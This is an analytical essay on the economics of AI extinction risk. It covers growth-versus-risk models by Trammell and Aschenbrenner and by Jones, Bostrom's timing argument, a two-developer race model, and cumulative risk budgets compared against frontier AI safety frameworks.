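At Alexander's even odds, refusing is clearly safer over any horizon people normally plan for, while at 0.1%, someone maximising the chance of survival would go ahead with little hesitation. Both choices follow from the same rule, so the disagreement is mostly about AI rather than how to make decisions under risk.

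The background risk is just as uncertain. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses annual extinction risks of 0.00385%, from domain experts, and 0.00016%, from superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). If deployment carried the same one-off risk of 2% but halved these annual risks instead, it would take about 1,050 years to improve the odds of survival using the experts' figure, and about 25,000 years using the superforecasters'. The argument that refusal is dangerous therefore holds only if the background risk is high and the AI system would reduce it.

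Another option, besides deploying now and refusing forever, is to wait. In the original example, each year of waiting lowers the chance of survival by about 0.05 percentage points. If ten years of safety research would cut the one-off risk from 2% to 1%, waiting would lower the chance of survival by about half a point but raise it by a full point through safer deployment. McAleese (2022) concludes more generally in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. He adds that waiting could make AI itself more dangerous, for example if computing hardware accumulates and allows a sudden jump in capability.

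### When faster progress lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to the speed of technological progress as a whole. In their first model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance that civilisation never suffers a human-made catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the total area under the hazard curve:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (time spent at level A) dA

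Faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each level. If a dangerous era has a hazard of 0.1% a year and lasts 100 years before the danger disappears, the chance of surviving it is 90.5%. If the same era lasts 50 years, the chance is 95.1%. People living through the acceleration might see the yearly risk rise faster and conclude that accelerating was a mistake, even though the total risk had fallen.

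Stopping progress would hold the hazard at its present level permanently. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival would drop below one half after 693 years and keep falling towards zero. If the hazard was never going to fall fast enough anyway, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so speeding up progress temporarily can't make eventual survival less likely.

All this gives reason for hope only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this without defending it. Their second model gives a reason to expect it. New technology always raises the hazard directly, but a planner can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends a growing share on safety. The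 hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

Whether the planner's hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. The parameter γ measures this, and is ½ for Cramer's square root, 1 for Kelly's logarithm and 2 for the utility function −1/w. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. With the logarithm, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is just too slow to prevent certain catastrophe.

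In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard is 0.1% a year, a figure taken from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, and civilisation's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilisation would skip a decade with a total risk of about 1.1%. By the same arithmetic, an AI system with a one-off 2% risk of extinction would have to advance technology by about 17 years to offset that risk.

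In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, a society can become both richer and safer by growing faster.

### Where the result fails

The result is about the danger of living with a technology, but developing it can also be dangerous, as with the one-off 2% risk above. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which destroys civilisation. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum thread about an earlier draft, a commenter observed that drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't make it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that in this case acceleration doesn't change the total risk, while stopping reduces it.

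Acceleration can even increase the total hazard if hurried experiments are more dangerous. Suppose researchers work twice as fast and finish in half the time. If the yearly hazard doubles, the total stays the same, but if it quadruples, the total doubles. *Strategy* (2026) quotes the revised paper's condition for this increase, which is that the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation". This condition seems plausible for AI, since a developer who trains the next model before understanding the last one has less chance to learn from mistakes.

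The result also requires every technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This is probably the most important exception for AI, because safety research needn't speed up when AI development does. The forum commenter also raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI benefits more than safe AI from extra computing power and from dividing the work among many researchers. If he is right, even a general acceleration would favour unsafe AI.

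Governments may also fail to behave like the planner in the model. Another commenter in the same thread argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Competition between AI developers could have a similar effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the hazard.

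When γ is below 1, the planner never spends enough to reduce the hazard to zero. Catastrophe is then certain at any rate of growth, but faster growth can bring it forward, so a civilisation that grows more slowly may last much longer.

In the first model, a civilisation that must cross the peak in risk to reach safety does better to cross it quickly, however high the peak is. A reply in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests instead that speeding through the dangerous period stops making sense if the peak is high enough. The height does matter to people with a limited horizon. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today and would be 1% a year for 20 years at the peak. Crossing the peak carries about as much risk as staying at today's level for 200 years, so anyone concerned only with their children's and grandchildren's lifetimes would be safer staying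 at today's level.

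## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

The survival odds in the last section left out the wealth and medicine that AI might bring. To include them, a planner has to decide how much extra consumption would make up for a given chance of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), does this with ordinary expected utility and a finite value for being alive.

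### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for every year it runs, and each year also brings a chance δ that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount every year. He sets the utility of being dead at zero, so the planner chooses T to maximise

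e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The number of people and the planner's discount rate only multiply this by a constant, so neither affects the choice. If humanity would otherwise have trillions of descendants, extinction prevents all of them from living, but success makes all of them richer.

Running the AI slightly longer loses expected utility in proportion to δ × u(c) and gains it in proportion to g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

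u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of an American life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000.

Jones assumes that the AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and that the yearly risk of extinction is either 1% or 2%, figures he calls "completely made up". At 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten.

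With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is e⁴ (about 55) times today's level. The chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%, and a planner with this utility function should accept that risk.

The result is very different if the value of extra consumption declines faster than it does under logarithmic utility. The parameter γ measures how fast it declines, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and equals 1 in the logarithmic case.

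| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility function is 7 − 1/c. People today already have a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7, so they have little to gain by risking extinction for more growth.

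If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. The cut-off is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Slower growth has the same effect as higher risk. If the AI raised growth to only 5% a year, a yearly risk of 1% would already be too high. This matters because Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that tasks AI can't yet do will delay the large gains in growth, while the dangers may come sooner, because damaging one weak link in an economy can be very costly.

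A planner who maximized expected consumption, with utility proportional to c and death counted as zero, would take much more risk. A year of life would always be worth one year of consumption, so if g was larger than δ, the planner would run the AI forever. Expected consumption would grow by 9% a year while the chance that anyone was alive to consume it fell towards zero. The all-in gambler behaves the same way, which may or may not be a mistake. In Jones's model, a curved utility function is enough to prevent this behaviour.

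### What extinction counts for

A growth-maximiser also uses the logarithm, but wouldn't run Jones's AI for a single day, because the growth criterion puts an infinite penalty on ruin. To see where the two part ways, consider a single gamble that multiplies consumption by ten or, with probability q, kills everyone. Jones's planner accepts it if

(1 − q) × (6 + ln 10) + q × 0 > 6

which is true for any q below 28%. The growth-maximiser refuses the gamble whenever q is above zero.

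The growth-maximiser and Jones's planner both average a logarithm over the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and differ only in the value they assign to extinction. The growth-maximiser treats extinction as zero consumption, while Jones's planner treats it as being as bad as living on e^(−6) of today's consumption, or about $99 a year. Replacing an ensemble average with a time average would not settle which value is right.

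Someone who finds 28% absurd can therefore keep logarithmic utility and expected value, and change the value of life. To bring the limit down to 1%, being alive today would need a utility of 228 instead of 6. A year of life would then be worth about $9 million, far more than figures like $250,000 that economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. But those payments are weak evidence of what people would give to prevent the end of humanity. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he notes that this could justify stricter limits.

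The cautious versions of the model also imply that very poor people would be better off dead. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less than that. The utility function may describe how rich people feel about becoming richer, but a planner couldn't use it for the whole world. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept larger risks. By his formula, someone with half the average consumption and γ = 2 would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at an 11% risk of extinction.

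### When AI also makes people live longer

In Jones's second model, the planner faces a one-time risk of extinction when the AI is introduced. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may fall by half. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

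| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit on acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it a great deal.

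Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. After allowing for births, the planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and mortality raises the total to 2%. Halving mortality reduces this to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. Even without any gain in consumption, that justifies a risk of extinction of up to 25%.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a much lower discount rate reduces the limit from 7% to 3% if mortality stays the same, because the planner places more value on the future that extinction would destroy. If mortality halves, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since the model keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die. But Jones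 shows that the effect doesn't require the number of births to grow. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50%.

### Counting only people alive today

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when they should want someone to launch *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He estimates that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

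(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

The 97% figure depends on the very large gain in lifespan and on valuing distant years of life as much as the next one. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people discounted their own future by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses in later calculations, the limit for the 1,400-year lifespan would fall to 44%.

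Waiting is usually better than launching at such risks, because safety research can reduce them. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying now (2.5%), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (0.07%), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. After that, ageing and disease kill more people during each year of waiting than the safer launch would save.

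For someone who wants civilisation to last as long as possible, only the background risk of extinction counts against waiting, because new generations replace the people who die. With the last section's illustrative figures, in which AI reduces that risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the same formula puts the launch about 44 years away, at a risk of 0.5%. Counting only existing people therefore makes the acceptable risk about forty times as high. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

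Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

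Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer inadequate. He objects that Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis and leave future generations for later. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. The calculation leaves out the concern that people alive today may have for future generations.

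Haggstrom's strongest objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. The surgery analogy is weak here because a patient chooses to risk their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. People would also want different launch dates, since, as Bostrom notes, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch and healthy young people can wait.

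### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much is worth paying to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% or 6% of GDP a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

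He compares this with Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to cut their economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. Jones admits there is little reason to think this was the ideal amount, and the comparison mainly shows that countries have accepted large costs to reduce risks of this size. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both exceed the 4.9% limit that his earlier model gives, with γ = 2, for an AI that raises growth but doesn't lengthen lives.

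How much society should spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1%, research can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones concludes in his March 2025 draft that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them.

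These results don't fit the $10 million valuation. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP costs about $134,000 per person, but reducing extinction risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The draft seems to measure the cost of spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns only about 40 cents, so optimal spending is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above roughly 2.5%. At 5%, the lower of the survey's two medians, the first dollar returns about $2, and spending around 10% of GDP a year for a decade would be justified. Large spending can therefore still be justified, but it requires a risk higher than 1% or research more effective than Jones assumes.

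### Cost-benefit analysis with unreliable probabilities

Nobody knows whether the extinction risk is 1% or 5%. Economists call this uncertainty *Knightian*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from risks with known odds. Insurers can count house fires, which affect about one house in 300 each year, but there is no such record for extinction. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh accepts that this uncertainty makes expected value harder to use. He still argues for keeping cost-benefit analysis, because without it people would have no disciplined way to account for how much extinction would destroy.

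The method often requires only a rough estimate. In the corrected spending example, a government needs to judge only whether the risk is above or below 2.5%, so it can choose correctly without knowing whether the risk is 5% or 20%. The calculation also shows which disagreements matter. In Jones's first model, a planner who sets γ to 1 would run the AI for 40 years, while one who sets it to 2 but agrees on everything else would run it for less than five.

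A planner may not need an exact value for extinction either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers without converting one into the other. In one scenario, a developer that puts safety research first has an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and its customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. Customers therefore lose 13% of that value for a 67-point reduction in risk, so the slower policy is better for anyone who thinks that permanently losing control of AI would be worse than losing about a fifth (13/67) of the value. The percentages are uncertain because the scenario relies on judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, but they could be wrong by a wide margin without changing the choice.

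The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in 2009 that the expected loss can be infinite if extreme outcomes are likely enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In that case, cost-benefit analysis gives no useful answer. Jones avoids this problem by giving death a finite value.

Leigh adds that uncertainty about extinction is a reason for more prevention, because nobody can learn from extinction and try again. He also argues that a firm or government developing a dangerous technology gets much of the benefit but bears only a fraction of the possible harm, an imbalance that even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't correct.

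### A race between two developers

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the US and China, who are competing to deploy human-level AI first. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is, the first to deploy wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer a loss D. Deployment costs I, so the expected payoffs are

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

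The other: −(1 − π)D

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, the prize is 100, deployment costs 10 and each developer loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The first to deploy expects 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, while the other expects −100. Each developer therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a developer compares them. In this example, going first is better whenever the prize is above 11, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value for the developer only if the prize is above 122, and for the two sides together only if it is above 233. Tan calls the range between 11 and 122 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the lower limit would stay at 11 and the upper limit would rise to 233.

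Each developer correctly included ruin in its expected value and chose the better of two bad options. Comparing growth rates instead wouldn't improve the decision, because if ruin means losing everything, both options have a 10% chance of it and so both have a growth rate of minus infinity. The harm arises because each developer ignores the other's losses and expects the other to deploy anyway.

The choice depends on that expectation. If both wait, each gets zero, which is better than the −20 from going first. A developer who thinks the rival will deploy with probability r expects −100r from waiting, and so should go first only if r is above 20%. If catastrophe means a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, r must be above 92%. A worse catastrophe can therefore deter developers who aren't already convinced that the race is unavoidable. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND reaches a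 similar result, with restraint becoming stable when the danger is large enough. Tan acknowledges this but argues that the result applies before a race begins. He predicts that even a serious accident wouldn't slow a race already under way. This seems too pessimistic, since an accident could change what each side expects the other to do.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a developer believes that its system is 90% safe and the rival's is 80% safe. Its expected loss from letting the rival go first is now 200, so it would rather deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The reasoning is sound if the developer's AI really is safer, but both developers can believe this about their own AI, and at least one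 of them must be wrong.

### Making the winner pay or share

Liability can change the comparison because only the developer who deploys has to pay it. Tan calculates that a developer should have to pay 2D, or 2,000 in the example, if its AI causes a catastrophe. This raises the prize needed for deployment from 11 to 233, the level at which deployment benefits the two sides combined. A liability of D would cover the harm to the other side, and would be enough if the alternative were that nobody deployed. The second D is needed because each developer expects to bear its own loss even if it waits.

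No developer could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after extinction nobody would be left to collect the payment. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deposit can be much smaller than 2D, because a developer who breaks the rule is certain to lose it, instead of having a 10% chance of losing it. In the example, a deposit of 200 has the same effect as a liability of 2,000, and with a prize of 100, a deposit of just over 80 is enough to remove the advantage of going first. The scheme depends on the certificate being correct, because a developer with a mistaken certificate would keep its deposit and could still cause a catastrophe.

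Tan also proposes sharing the prize, so that losing the race matters less. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it to prevent premature deployment. Developers could agree to this in advance through a *windfall clause*, a promise to distribute exceptional profits from AI. But Tan assumes that the winner gains decisive military and economic power over the loser, who would then have no way to enforce the promise.

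## Setting a limit on catastrophic risk across repeated deployments

Tan's deposit scheme depends on someone certifying that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, so it needs a definition of "safe enough". Regulators of older technologies have set numerical targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep serious damage to a reactor's core below one event in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and large early releases of radioactive material below one in 100,000. American and European aviation regulators want any system failure that would bring down an airliner to have an average probability below about one in a billion per flight hour.

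Regulators derived the aviation figure by dividing a total allowed accident rate among possible failures. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by faulty systems per ten million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner's systems can fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and gave each way a hundredth of the total.

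The nuclear target applies to each reactor separately and doesn't limit a country's total risk. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of at least one accident would be 1% a year and 33% over 40 years. A country can tolerate that risk because core damage usually doesn't cause ruin. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and the industry learned from the accident. No one would be left to learn from extinction, so a limit for AI has to cover the whole series of deployments.

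### Capability levels instead of probabilities

AI developers have borrowed the *safety case* from these industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes two earlier proposals that justify safety cases for AI by citing their record in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case argues that a system meets a standard, but somebody still has to set that standard.

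The European Union leaves companies to set their own limits on catastrophic risk. Those that sign its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must write down and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, and complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that companies must define their risk tiers by measurable capabilities and fix them in advance, which stops them from relaxing the standard when a release is due. The code sets no maximum probability of harm, though it does ask companies to forecast when they will reach their next risk tier and allows them to give these dates as probability distributions.

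OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under its two capability levels, a "High" model significantly increases existing dangers, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and a "Critical" model creates dangers without precedent. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. In that document, OpenAI says that it estimates the probability of harm, but does not say what probability it would accept.

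A model that reaches the top level can still be released. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model broadly two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. A capability level therefore determines how much protection a model needs, but the remaining risk is a matter of judgement.

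Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the listed capability levels. For a model that does reach one, the company weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what other public models can do. It acknowledges that this judgement often involves "some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once their models pass certain thresholds. Some of these thresholds contain numbers, but the numbers measure capability or the size of a disaster. One threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and another concerns weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19.

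| | What the limit applies to | Highest acceptable probability | Does it add up risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulator | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Within one reactor |
| Aviation regulators | Each catastrophic system failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Within one aircraft design |
| EU code | Tiers that each company defines | None set | No |
| OpenAI | High and Critical capabilities | None | No |
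| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | None | No |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | None | Across current models, but not over time |

Anthropic comes closest to keeping a running total of catastrophic risk. Every three to six months, it must publish a report assessing the overall risk from all its public models. But each report describes the risk at one date. If "low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per reporting period, Anthropic could correctly rate the risk as low in 20 consecutive reports while the cumulative risk reached about 2%.

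Capability levels are useful because a developer can find out with a few hundred tests whether a model solves 10% or 60% of a set of hacking problems, but cannot measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe that way. The drawback is that models below the lowest level count as adding no risk, however many a company releases.

### Dividing up a total risk budget

A developer that wants a limit on the whole series can work backwards from it. Let R be the highest acceptable chance of ruin over n deployments. If each carries the same risk p, then 1 − (1 − p)^n must be no more than R, which gives

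p ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

To keep the chance of humanity's ruin below 1% over 20 deployments, each deployment can carry a risk of at most about 0.05%, or roughly 1% divided by 20.

The shares don't have to be equal. The chance of ruin is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so any division that adds up to 1% keeps the total within the limit, even if one flaw could cause several of the failures. A developer that allows 0.5% for one important release has 0.5% left for the other 19, or about 0.026% each.

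Over a series without end, any constant risk still leads to ruin. At 0.05% per release, the chance of survival falls below one half after 1,386 releases. For risks that change, two bounds apply:

1 − Σpᵢ ≤ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… ≤ e^(−Σpᵢ)

If the sum of the risks is infinite, the right-hand side is zero and eventual ruin is certain. If the sum is finite and no release is certain to end in ruin, some chance of permanent survival remains.

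| Risk of the nth release | Sum of all risks | Survival after 1,000 releases | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | Infinite | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% divided by n | Infinite | 92.8% | 0 |
| 1% divided by n² | 1.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1%, then halving | 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 50%, then halving | 100% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

A finite sum is a poor target by itself because, over any period that people can plan for, the size of the sum matters more than whether it is finite. In the table, setting the risk of the nth release at 1% divided by n leads to certain ruin in the limit, but the chance of survival stays above one half for about 7 × 10²⁹ releases. Starting at 50% and halving the risk with each release leaves a real chance of surviving forever, but most civilisations that tried it would be gone after two releases.

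To make a 1% risk budget last forever, a developer could allocate half of it to the first release, a quarter to the second, and so on. The 20th release could then carry a risk of only about 1 in 105 million. Since later models will probably be more capable, the strictest limits would apply to the models that are hardest to make safe.

### More releases and more developers

A 1% risk budget for 20 deployments lasts five years at one release per quarter, but only 20 months at one per month. If the public cares about the risk over five years, a developer that moves from quarterly to monthly releases must cut the risk of each release to a third. Other developers' releases count against the same budget, because humanity can be ruined only once. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies.

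| Over five years | Releases | Total risk at 0.05% each | Limit per release for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, quarterly | 20 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| One developer, monthly | 60 | 3.0% | 0.017% |
| Twelve developers, quarterly | 240 | 11.3% | 0.0042% |
| Twelve developers, monthly | 720 | 30.2% | 0.0014% |

These totals apply only if a monthly release is as dangerous as a quarterly one. If developers merely split the same changes into smaller updates, each update may carry a third of the risk, leaving the total unchanged. A limit on each release is therefore easy to evade. A model with a 0.1% risk would fail a 0.05% limit, but two updates with half the risk each would pass. Google DeepMind compares each new version's capabilities with those of the last version it fully assessed, so that small improvements can't add up unnoticed, but it has no similar rule for risk.

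OpenAI responds to its faster release schedule with automated tests it can run on every model, plus occasional deeper checks. It also expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse existing ones. This is efficient, but if the limit on total risk is fixed, more frequent releases require more evidence about each one. A flaw in a reused safeguard can also cause failures in several releases.

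When several developers release models, each can argue that its own adds little to the danger that others have already created. This is sometimes true: if anyone can already download a model that helps people build weapons, a second model with the same ability may hardly change the risk. But each company's baseline includes the other companies' releases, so twelve developers could each correctly describe a 0.05% increase in risk as small and together add 0.6% in one round of releases.

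The companies have put conditions on using this argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a reckless rival only if doing so doesn't "meaningfully increase" overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument. None of these conditions limits how often a company can use it.

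A company that kept strictly to its own share might also achieve little. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case for safety. Its reasoning is plausible, but it leaves no one responsible for the shared budget, whereas aviation's budget works because regulators apply it to every manufacturer.

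### Three rules for one release

Even with a single developer, the budget is only one way to decide. Suppose a developer can release a model now, release it after a year of safety work, or never release it. The year of work would cut the risk that the model causes extinction by 80%, but would also reduce its benefits somewhat. The model would also slightly reduce other extinction risks, perhaps by helping to detect pandemics.

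| | Now | In a year | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model causes extinction | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0 |
| Reduction in other extinction risks (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Net increase in extinction risk (percentage points) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Benefit if all goes well | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

Someone who maximises expected utility needs to know how bad extinction is compared with the benefit of an immediate release. If the harm is less than about 30 times the benefit, they should release now. Between 30 and about 4,700 times, they should wait a year, and above that they should never release. Any of the three options can be right under this rule, depending on a number that people disagree about enormously. The rule also sets no limit on the total risk. A developer who keeps finding releases worth a 0.2% risk of extinction will keep taking it, and after 347 of them extinction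 is more likely than not.

A decision-maker who maximises survival doesn't need that number. They would never release the model, because both releases raise the risk of extinction. If the reduction in other risks were 0.05 points instead of 0.02, they would release it in a year. But the benefit of 0.95 doesn't affect either decision, so they would give up a cure for cancer to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Their choice can also depend on the time horizon, as in the earlier example where deployment improved the odds of survival only after 40 years.

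A cap of 0.05% per release forbids releasing now and allows the other two options, but doesn't choose between them. A cap of 1% on total risk would allow all three if the developer had used only 0.3% so far. A developer could treat the per-release cap as permission to take a 0.05% risk of extinction for a trivial product. The cap can also block a release that lowers the overall risk of extinction. If a pandemic were spreading and an immediate release would cut other extinction risks by 0.5 percentage points, the release would lower total risk by 0.3 points, but its own 0.2% risk would still exceed the cap. Counting only the net risk would fix this, but it would let developers claim credit for speculative benefits.

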